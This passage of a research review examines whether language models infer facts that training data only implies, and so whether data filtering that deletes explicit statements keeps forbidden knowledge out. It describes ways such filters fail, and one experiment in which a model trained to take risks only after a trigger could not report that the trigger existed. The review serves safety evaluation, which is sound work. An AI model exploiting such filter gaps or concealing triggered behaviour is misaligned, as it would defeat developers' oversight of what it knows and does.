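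Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin is much harder, because even an ideal observer needs at least 122 tosses to be right 90% of the time. Every model preferred "80%", whichever coin it had trained on, but the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. By comparing the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore combined information from at least about a hundred examples. But someone who asked a model trained on the 70% coin would usually have got the wrong answer, so a model can contain information about a hidden fact without stating that fact when asked.

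The function task used 19 rules with random six-letter names. If a function turns 19 into 6, it might divide by three and round down, or it might subtract 13. A second example, 30 to 10, rules out subtracting 13. GPT-3.5 could often define simple rules correctly, but its results were erratic. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. In a separate experiment with larger constants, it did well even on *x* + 883. It struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition.

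The model could also find an input that would produce a given output, though it had trained on these functions only from input to output. The reversal curse gave some reason to expect failure, but the researchers suggest that the model succeeded because it already knew how to invert simple arithmetic. Combining two inferred functions was harder. The model beat the baselines by only 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another and by 20 when adding or subtracting their outputs, even though the training data included examples of both operations with other functions.

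A code name may help a model by giving it one place to collect the evidence. The mixture task provided no such name. Each training document used one of two hidden rules, and nothing indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 scored low, but above its baseline, when asked to pick out exactly the two rules from a list of five. It could also often tell that there were two rules.

In the parity task, no single example determined the value of any variable, but examples could be combined to do so. For instance, if *A* + *B* + *C* is odd and *B* + *C* is even, then *A* must be 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two sizes of Llama 3 also beat their baselines after training on 12 times as many examples.

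For most tests, the baseline was how likely the model was to give an item's correct answer when asked about a different hidden item. This controls for answers the model tends to give regardless of the item, much as the SOCRATES checks for guessing do. For example, a model that would call any unfamiliar function *x* + 14 would be right about the function that really is *x* + 14 without having inferred it.

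### The same documents in a prompt

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning by putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. They did not let it write out its reasoning. Its average score was lower than after fine-tuning on all five tasks. It beat the baseline on functions and mixtures but essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. In a smaller test on cities, the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

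The comparison favoured fine-tuning, which used thousands of examples about each hidden value, and the researchers had designed the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. But increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference, so the small number was probably not the main problem. The results suggest that the models worked out the hidden values during training rather than by recalling and analysing the examples when asked. A developer who tests a filter by putting the remaining documents in a prompt and asking for an immediate answer could therefore miss what a model would learn by training on them.

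GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. They left the functions task out of this comparison because of the cost. In the city task, GPT-4 also learned the distances more accurately, with a typical error of about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage there lay in using what it had learned. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI may have designed and fine-tuned the two models differently. In the parity task, the smaller Llama 3 model was better than the larger one at stating the variables' values.

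### Whether the result holds on newer models

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They froze the original parameters and trained small added components called adapters. With adapters in every layer, the model inferred almost nothing in either task. With an adapter in a single well-chosen layer, it did well on the function 3*x* + 2 and had some success identifying Tokyo. The researchers think the smaller adapter probably worked better because it overfitted less to the training examples. The result therefore carries over only partly to a newer model and depends heavily on the training method.

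In several tasks, the adapter added nearly the same vector to the network's internal state regardless of the text's subject. Researchers call this a steering vector because it pushes the model towards a particular concept or behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained such a vector directly, it produced similar inferences. They propose that the model already represents the hidden concept and that training finds a direction leading to it. This would explain how a model trained on distances can answer a question about food, since its knowledge of Tokyo already includes the food. The account is incomplete because repeated training runs for the same function produced quite different vectors.

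If the proposal is right, hints are most dangerous when the model already has the concept they point to. A filter that removes only explicit statements would leave that concept in place. A topic filter might remove so much text that the model never learns the concept, but these experiments did not test that.

How a model stores its existing knowledge also seems to matter. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught eleven open models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. For example, places in Europe might all have the label "crab" and places in Asia "zebra". After learning that Paris goes with "crab", a model that has found the rule should give Munich the same label. They built 70 such tasks, each from a relation that the models might already know, such as a place's continent.

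Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new items varied greatly between relations. The best predictor was how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original relation from the network's internal states before fine-tuning. Within each model, this accuracy correlated with success on new items at 0.87 to 0.92, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how common its subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training items. A model may therefore be able to state a fact but not use it in an induction. Developers might be able to use such a classifier to identify risky kinds of hints before training on them, though the experiment tested arbitrary labels, not filtered facts.

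A model that infers unstated facts will also infer false ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that the same mechanism produced both correct inferences from new facts and hallucinations in five models. This mechanism associates concepts whether or not one causes the other. This makes the model less reliable for someone who can't check its answers.

### Behaviour that the training data never describes

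In some striking recent results, the hidden value is a habit of the model itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes these results as inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model must find a pattern across many examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated several such experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, they trained a Gemma 2 model to choose the riskier of two options. When they then asked about its attitude to risk, all its answers matched the training.

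In another experiment, a model learned to steer conversations so that the other person would say a secret word. When asked about the word afterwards, it gave matching answers in 56–72% of cases, depending on the word and the training method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately.

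These results show that induction extends beyond cities and arithmetic, but they have limits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour improved some self-descriptions but did not consistently improve results on measures of capability or flattery. Self-descriptions get worse when a behaviour appears only after a trigger, according to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only after a trigger, it learned to do so but could not report that the trigger existed. Hints that appear only in one specialised context might similarly fail to affect answers elsewhere.

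Narrow training can also change a model without any valid inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry used fewer than 100 examples for each copy and expected one to become more conservative and the other more liberal. Both copies' political answers differed from the original model's, but they were similar to each other and had no clear partisan direction. The copies may have learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent. If Terry had trained only one copy, some of the changes might have looked like a conclusion drawn from the data.

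The extent of such changes may be easier to predict than their content. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that behaviour learned in one domain spread to a given second domain at a similar rate across model families and sizes. Changes to the training settings that limited the spread generally also limited how well the model learned the intended behaviour.

### Hints in a real corpus

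*Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can learn a fact that no training document states. A filter that removes explicit statements of the fact would have deleted nothing from the city data, because no document identified City 50337. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in pretraining.

Each city was the subject of one in five training examples. In a corpus of a hundred million documents, the same 5,045 examples would make up about one document in 20,000. Chang and colleagues found that in pretraining, the gain from each encounter with a fact tends to fade before the next, so spreading the hints out could keep their effects from accumulating.

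The experiment also trained the model only on its answers to questions about distances, which were the informative part of each example. In an ordinary article, a revealing number is one word among hundreds, and most of the training goes into predicting the others. The city examples used the same code every time, whereas real documents may refer to one thing by several names or leave it unnamed. The poor scores in the mixture task suggest that induction without a shared name is much harder.

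The researchers concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. They based that judgement on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The replication used a Gemma model with only 12 billion parameters, so it does not show how well a leading 2026 model would do.

Induction could be easier from real text. The researchers note that pretraining data is more varied than their examples, which might help, and Berglund's results with paraphrases support this. Real hints can also be much stronger than a single coin toss. Mehri and Schütze give the example of a writer called Mary who grew up in France, attended French schools and writes books in French, though no text states her native language. If these facts were independent and each made French ten times as likely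 relative to the alternatives, the three together would favour it by 1,000 to 1. They are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a model would still need far fewer hints than it did with the coins.

The number of hints that remain after filtering is a poor measure of risk by itself. A few strong hints about a named person may reveal more than thousands of weak ones about something that each document describes differently, especially if the model already assigns a high probability to the conclusion.

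## Combining learned facts by writing out the steps

In most of the failures described so far, the model had to answer immediately. Users can usually let a model write out its reasoning first, and many current models do this by default.

### The bridge entity as ordinary input

A model asked for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* might first write "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon." Lennon's name is then part of the input, so the model only has to answer a single-hop question, who Lennon's spouse was.

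Writing out the steps avoids the main obstacles to latent composition. It can work even if the marriage is stored in the early layers and no training text has used it as a second hop. A longer chain needs more text but not more layers, because each fact gets its own pass through the network.

When a model writes out the steps, the remaining difficulty is recalling each fact. If it writes the right bridge entity with probability *p*₁ and then recalls the second fact with probability *p*₂, its chance of success is about *p*₁*p*₂. In Balesni and colleagues' fourth experiment, Llama 3 8B scored 20% without written steps. Based on its recall of the single facts, we would expect it to score about 64% with them, assuming it splits the question correctly. Accuracy falls gradually as chains get longer. With 95% recall at each step, a model would succeed about 90% of the time with two facts and 81%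 with four.

Writing out the steps helps less when a model has learned a fact only in the opposite direction from the one it needs, because of the reversal curse. In Swanson's case, a user who asks whether fish oil might help Raynaud's patients names both, so the model can write down what it knows about each and compare. If the user asks only what might help these patients, the model has to get from blood viscosity to fish oil. That could fail if every article mentioned fish oil first, but a single page listing substances that make blood less viscous might be enough.

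### Written reasoning and recall

Writing can also help a model recall individual facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which needed only one fact. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once in a given number of attempts, and in some cases almost twice as likely.

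Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

Related facts helped more. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model was wrong if it answered immediately but right if it first listed the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

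A developer who tests whether a filter removed a premise by asking the model for immediate answers may therefore miss knowledge that the model can still recall. The measured compositionality gap could also change, because it counts only questions whose two facts the model appears to know. But better scores with reasoning do not prove that the model is combining facts. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that multi-step questions benefited more from reasoning than simple ones, although they had too few multi-step questions to rule out a difference.

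Written reasoning can also spread errors. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A model that lacks the first fact in a chain may invent a bridge entity and then state a true fact about the wrong person.

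### Whether deleting the conclusion is enough

In situation (b), where the model writes out steps before answering, an explicit-statement filter will usually fail if the remaining text contains two facts that together lead to the conclusion and the model can recall both. GPT-4o's 92.8% score on SOCRATES and the success of fine-tuned models with invented couples support this. The filter counts as sufficient only if the model does no better than chance, so it can fail even when the model often makes mistakes.

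Writing out the steps does not always help. Llama became much worse at using written steps when its fine-tuning data contained no examples of them, so a model that has learned both facts does not always combine them. The premises may also be too rare for the model to have learned them. If a conclusion rests on thousands of weak hints, writing out the steps would help only if the model could recall enough of the hints or had already inferred the hidden fact during training.

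### Finding which facts belong together

All of these questions give the model a starting point. Noticing without a prompt that two facts belong together is a much larger task, because even 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs. Suppose 50 of those pairs imply something important, and a model recognises all 50 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 50,000 false leads along with the 50 good ones. If a user names one of the two facts, only 9,999 pairs remain, and the same error rate gives about ten false leads.

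Software can narrow the search by looking for shared terms. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats Swanson's comparison using the titles of medical articles. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 different terms and the fish oil titles 1,059, but only 27 terms appeared in both, including "blood viscosity" and "platelet aggregation". A person can read that list in a minute, but the program started with the right two literatures, which an unprompted model would have to find itself.

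Candidate links also need checking. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), most possible paths between concepts in a large network of knowledge are scientifically meaningless. *SKiM-GPT* describes a system in which an automated search proposes links between biomedical literatures and a language model evaluates the evidence for them.

Researchers have tested models on both choosing papers and combining them. In *ResearchBench* (2025), models received a research question and 75 papers, and chose the papers that could inspire an answer. They did surprisingly well, although they tended to favour papers close to the question's subject. Accuracy stopped improving once models reached around 70 billion parameters.

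The task is harder with a realistic number of papers. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped or could have helped their own projects. Systems then had to find those papers among about 191,000, given only each project's starting question. The best conventional search system, which ranks papers by similarity of meaning, placed 48% of the helpful papers in its top 20. Agents that could search repeatedly found 42%, and one built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 51%, even though that model may have seen the finished projects in training. Similarity was a poor guide because the helpful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers that the scientists had rejected.

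A model that has chosen the right papers must still combine them. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh et al., 2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that combined them. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, meaning its answers were often on the right topic but missed the main contribution. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. After training on this task, Qwen3-4B scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

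In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier papers cited by a published paper and asked for five guesses at the published paper's idea. Across 643 papers, between 3.4% and 15.0% of single models' guesses matched, depending on the model and the field. When four models reviewed one another's guesses and a tournament selected the best, the average rose to 36.0%. It was still 31.1% for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the papers cannot explain most of the success. Other language models judged whether the guesses matched, and they often disagreed about the tournament's winners.

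These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about filtering. They put the literature in the prompt or in a searchable collection, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to notice connections among facts it had learned. The bibliographies also make the task easier, because the people who had the idea chose the papers. But a research idea does not follow from a bibliography the way the identity of Lennon's wife follows from two facts, so a model that scores low might still draw simple inferences.

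The search problem makes a model somewhat less likely to volunteer a conclusion that nobody has thought to ask about. But a filter that removes only explicit statements of the conclusion is still not enough in situation (b), where the user already asks the right question. Someone looking for a particular piece of forbidden knowledge usually knows its subject, and naming that subject gives the model a starting point.

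### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers often improve written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes responses that reach the right answer more likely. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

They used 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and applying func_15 to the result gives "«a»«b»". Applying them in the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order.

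The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions for each function, with the definitions removed from the prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, and tested the model on functions left out of this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Accuracy on these longer problems barely changed when the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on single functions, or fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems.

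Before the second stage, the model ignored the combination in more than half of the three-function problems, often working out only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, can help distinguish a new skill from better use of an old one. If the earlier version eventually solves the same problems, training has mainly made the model succeed more often at problems it could already solve. The gap between the two versions shrank with more attempts on one- and two-function problems, but on five-function problems it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with about a thousand. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a new skill.

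Training on combinations also mattered in other experiments, but their results conflict on what reinforcement learning can do without earlier examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on combined problems did not help unless earlier fine-tuning had included some simpler combinations. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's result. One possible explanation is that Llama had already seen many nested functions in ordinary computer code.

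The skill can carry over to another task. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan's training on strings raised Llama's accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% if it had first learned basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning. Without those skills, it failed completely. If facts behave like these skills, deleting a premise would protect better than deleting the conclusion, because a general ability to combine facts is of little use when one of them is missing. Yuan's problems specified which functions to use and in what order, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can find facts that belong together.

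Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions and rewarded correct answers. On the same kind of question, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected wording rose by 27.1 percentage points, but the paper's measure of recall rose by only 9.9 points, so much of the larger gain may reflect the form of the answers. Recall also rose on question sets the model had not trained on, by 4.2 points on one and 0.6 on another. Those gains probably come from better access to facts the model had already stored, since the trivia questions could teach it few of the answers in the other sets.

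Both kinds of improvement can make the remaining premises more useful, but neither restores a fact that the filter removed unless the new training data contains it. A developer who tests a filter right after pretraining should repeat the test after reinforcement learning, because the finished model may be able to draw conclusions that the earlier version missed.

### Conclusions in the next model's training data

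Written reasoning can also become training data. Suppose a model reads that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, then writes that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. If a developer trains another model on that sentence, the second model learns the conclusion as a single-hop fact, so a conclusion that was available only in situation (b) becomes available in situation (a).

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this method to improve Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They put the training documents in a prompt, asked a model what follows from one of them, given the others, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. They also had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences.

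After ordinary fine-tuning on descriptions of fictional celebrities, Gemini could almost never name the person from the description if the training documents had always put the name first. With the added inferences, its accuracy was close to perfect. Another dataset used invented words to describe 110 categories of animals and objects. For example, the documents might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the test would ask whether gruds are rony. The added inferences improved accuracy on such questions, often beyond what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt. They helped much less when the only fact the training data gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

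Lampinen and colleagues think the improvement came from writing out conclusions that were already implicit in the documents, which made them easier to learn. No outside information was added to the data. They tested only one model, mostly on nonsense words, and note that more plausible names might give different results.

The method also faces the pair-search problem. A few thousand short documents may fit in a prompt, but a web corpus does not, so a rewriting model can connect two documents only if some process puts them in the same prompt. Rewriting one page at a time would mainly expose conclusions whose premises are all on that page. A rewriting model trained on unfiltered text could also add a filtered fact that it learned in training, rather than deriving it from the documents.

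If the developer filters documents and then has a model rewrite them, the filter never checks the new sentences. Filtering again after the rewrite would catch many conclusions that the original documents only implied, because the new sentences state them explicitly.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test their method on filtered data, but their original documents similarly contained the premises without the test conclusions. To test filtering directly, researchers could remove every statement of certain conclusions from a corpus, have one model rewrite the rest, and train a second model on the result. They would then ask the second model for the conclusions without letting it write out steps. They should also train a comparison model on the same amount of rewritten text, produced from prompts that never contained both premises. This would show whether any leak came from connecting the documents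 or from the rewriting model's own knowledge.

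## Whether composition without written steps improves with model size and reasoning training

Deleting a conclusion from the training data usually protects little if the premises remain and the model can write out its reasoning. In most experiments, models revealed removed conclusions less often when they had to answer immediately, but many of those experiments used small or old models. If models get better at combining facts without written steps as they grow, a filter that works for one model could fail for the next, even with the same training data.

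### Reasons for and against growth

Larger models usually have more layers, which leaves more room for a second lookup after the first. They can also store more copies of each fact, which makes it less likely that the layer order prevents composition. With *n* copies of both facts at random depths, the share of questions a network could answer is

1 − (*n*!)² / (2*n*)!

A third copy would raise the share from 83% to 95%. Developers also tend to train larger models on more text, which gives each fact more chances to appear as the second hop of some combination. Ye and colleagues' networks needed that exposure.

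On the other hand, a larger model can memorise more of its training data as separate statements, so it has less need to learn a general way of combining them. Size alone made no difference in Karmim and colleagues' GPT-2 models. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* cites earlier work in which signs of the first lookup became stronger in larger models while the second hardly improved. A network can also do only a limited number of lookups in a row before it has to produce a word.

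### The depth argument

The argument about sequential lookups goes as follows:

1. In a chain of *k* facts, each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the network can't do them all at once.
2. While a standard network is working out its next word, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can also move from earlier words to later ones, but never back down.
3. Each lookup must therefore happen in higher layers than the previous one.
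4. If a lookup takes at least *m* layers, a network with *L* layers can do at most *L*/*m* of them in sequence.
5. Writing a word sends the result back to the first layer, so a chain of thought removes the limit.

A network with 32 layers could chain at most eight facts if it needed four layers for each lookup. Doubling the number of layers would double that limit, but widening each layer would not change it.

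In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument precise by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest sequence that must run in order. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

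Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models of 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Most of these steps are small pieces of arithmetic, so the bounds don't measure how many facts a model can chain together. The researchers also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, are likely to have less depth than ordinary ones. Adding parameters this way may therefore do little to allow longer chains.

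The limit does not apply to memorised answers. A large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table and skip the chain, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the size of the computations they consider. Similarly, a direct association between Russ and Showing needs only one lookup, however many facts it came from.

A shortage of layers also can't explain most failures on two-hop questions. In Biran and colleagues' work on Llama 3 8B, the answer was typically readable by about layer 14 of 32, which left many layers unused. Models usually fail because their upper layers lack the second fact or can't use the bridge entity. More layers would therefore matter most for longer chains.

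### A larger model can overfit

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, tested whether larger networks are better at inferring missing facts. They trained networks of different sizes on single facts and withheld some that followed from the others. For instance, a network trained on the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father should infer that A is C's grandfather. Each network had to pick the right answer from ten options without writing out steps.

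The design is closer than most two-hop tests to a filter that removes explicit statements. It withholds plainly stated facts but keeps their premises and many similar conclusions in the data. In artificial worlds, adding more of these similar conclusions improved inference up to a point, which supports the idea that a model can learn from the conclusions a filter leaves in how to derive the ones it removes.

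The researchers first used 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities. Larger networks always fitted the training data better, but after long training, increasing network size beyond a certain point made predictions of the withheld facts worse. The pattern was noisy when the facts were written as sentences and clear when random numbers replaced the names.

Wang and colleagues compared each network at its best point in training as well as at the end. They report that larger networks can match the best result, but that the extra size isn't needed to reach it. The harm came from training for too long. In their artificial worlds, they usually trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples. That would be about 33 passes through a collection as large as the real one, which is more often than developers normally repeat most web pages.

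They also related the smallest sufficient size to the complexity of the facts. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

*H* = *N* (log *λ* + *h*)

Here *N* is the number of entities, *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which entities are linked, and *h* measures how unpredictable the relations are along a random walk through the links. In the experiments, each extra bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. Adding 1,000 entities at 10 bits each would require about 1.24 million more parameters. Earlier work found that models can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that inferring facts takes far more capacity than storing them.

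If this relationship holds for real text, a model that is too small for its data should infer more as it grows, until it reaches the best result the data allows. The experiments give little idea of where a frontier model falls on that curve. The nine wrong options were also chosen at random, so a network could sometimes rule out those of the wrong kind without making the inference.

Long training had the opposite effect in *Grokked Transformers*, where networks learned to compose only when training continued long after they had memorised the training data. The questions in that paper named both relations in the chain, while Wang and colleagues' networks had to work out which chain implied "grandfather". Nobody has shown that this difference explains the disagreement.

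### Scores on commercial models

The best recent scores on natural facts come from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, in which Greenblatt tested models on number-linked questions with and without filler text after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
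| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

Accuracy clearly rose between GPT-4 (2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025), although Claude Opus 4 was more accurate than the newer Opus 4.5. It is much less clear that size caused the rise, because the developers have not published the sizes of these models and also changed the training data and methods.

Every model scored at or near chance with four hops. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as from two to three, it would have scored about 19%. A limit on sequential lookups would produce the sharper drop that occurred, although the longer questions also used somewhat different facts.

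Greenblatt's questions about sums are better evidence that it matters whether steps must happen in sequence. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps, and proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A network can look up both numbers at once and add them (92 + 76 = 168), and Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts. The harder question asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82), but the network needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

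The same thing happened on larger sets of similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% when the answer was the sum and 36.0% when it had to name the element with that atomic number. Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. The harder set also left out facts about atomic numbers, but the main difference between the sets was the extra lookup that depended on the sum. Models also struggled with longer sums, which Greenblatt had expected them to handle better, so recalling many facts at once seems to be a problem too.

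The effect of filler suggests that these models weren't using all their available depth. Filler gives a standard network more places to compute but almost no extra depth. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula for the largest Gemma 3 model, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to a depth bound of more than 11,000. Filler still raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score by 14 percentage points, perhaps by giving it more chances to recall the facts.

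Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the second three, no model reliably beat chance (33.3%). The standard 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

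These models had received no training after pretraining. By contrast, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem. Opus 4.5 has a skill that the other models lacked, but the comparison can't separate the effects of size, data and later training. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of in-prompt reasoning early in pretraining. Doing so might improve composition without making the model larger, so model size alone would be a poor guide to when to retest a filter.

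### A time horizon for immediate answers

Researchers could also summarise a model's immediate answers across many kinds of task as a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do by how long they take people. A model with a 3-minute horizon, for example, could manage tasks that take a person about 3 minutes.

Projections of such a horizon depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon without written steps was 3 minutes in mid-2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach 12 minutes by mid-2028 and 48 minutes by mid-2030. If it doubled every nine months, it would reach about 19 minutes and 2 hours by the same dates, and if it doubled every fifteen months, only about 9 and 28 minutes. These projections all assume steady growth, but growth could slow if model depth starts to limit it, or speed up if developers adopt designs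 that allow more sequential computation.

The horizon is only indirect evidence of how well models combine learned facts. A question may take a person three minutes because it needs a long calculation or includes a complicated passage, and neither requires the model to combine two facts from separate training documents. A model can also get better at such tasks by doing each step more accurately, without chaining more steps.

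The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how hard composition is for a model. Someone who knows the elements and Euler's age at death can solve the harder of Gao's questions in seconds, yet Opus 4.5 failed every time. Filtering also tends to leave a model with obscure facts it has rarely combined, while benchmarks often test common knowledge and familiar skills. A rising horizon is a reason to expect more leaks in immediate answers, but not to expect leaks to double whenever the horizon does.

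### Networks that reuse their layers

Zhang and colleagues' shared-layer model is a looped, or recurrent-depth, network. It passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a word, which adds depth without adding parameters.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* tested such networks on questions that combined two facts, both of which had appeared only in isolation during training. Ye and colleagues' networks had failed in this case. A network that used its four layers twice learned to answer these questions. An ordinary four-layer network did not, and neither did an eight-layer network that used as much computation as the looped one. The eight-layer network often identified the bridge entity but couldn't complete the second lookup. Using the four layers four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

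The researchers then tried longer chains in a world of 200 entities, moving on to longer questions only when a network had mastered the shorter ones. A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts, and with more loops during testing it could handle up to 24. The shorter chains took most of the training. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four facts but very few more to reach 19, as if it had learned a general procedure it could repeat.

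As loops were added, the network's preference for the right answer grew, peaked and then weakened, which the researchers call overthinking. Too many loops also hurt larger models trained on ordinary text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, two models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained with four loops on 7.7 trillion tokens. On a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four, then fell to 64% after eight.

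Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested Ouro on composition. For example, they told the models that Bob has box D and that box D contains blue, then asked what colour is in Bob's box. Accuracy rose from 58.3% after the first loop to 93.8% after the third in the smaller model, and from 65.3% to 99.5% in the larger one. Both models were already nearly perfect on single facts after one loop, so the later loops mainly helped them combine facts.

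To find out what had changed, Mu and Wang took the signal that determines what the network looks for at the end of the prompt and copied it from the third loop into the first. This corrected 90% of the smaller model's early mistakes and 97% of the larger model's. Copying signals from other questions corrected only 24% and 21%, about as many as guessing would. On natural questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

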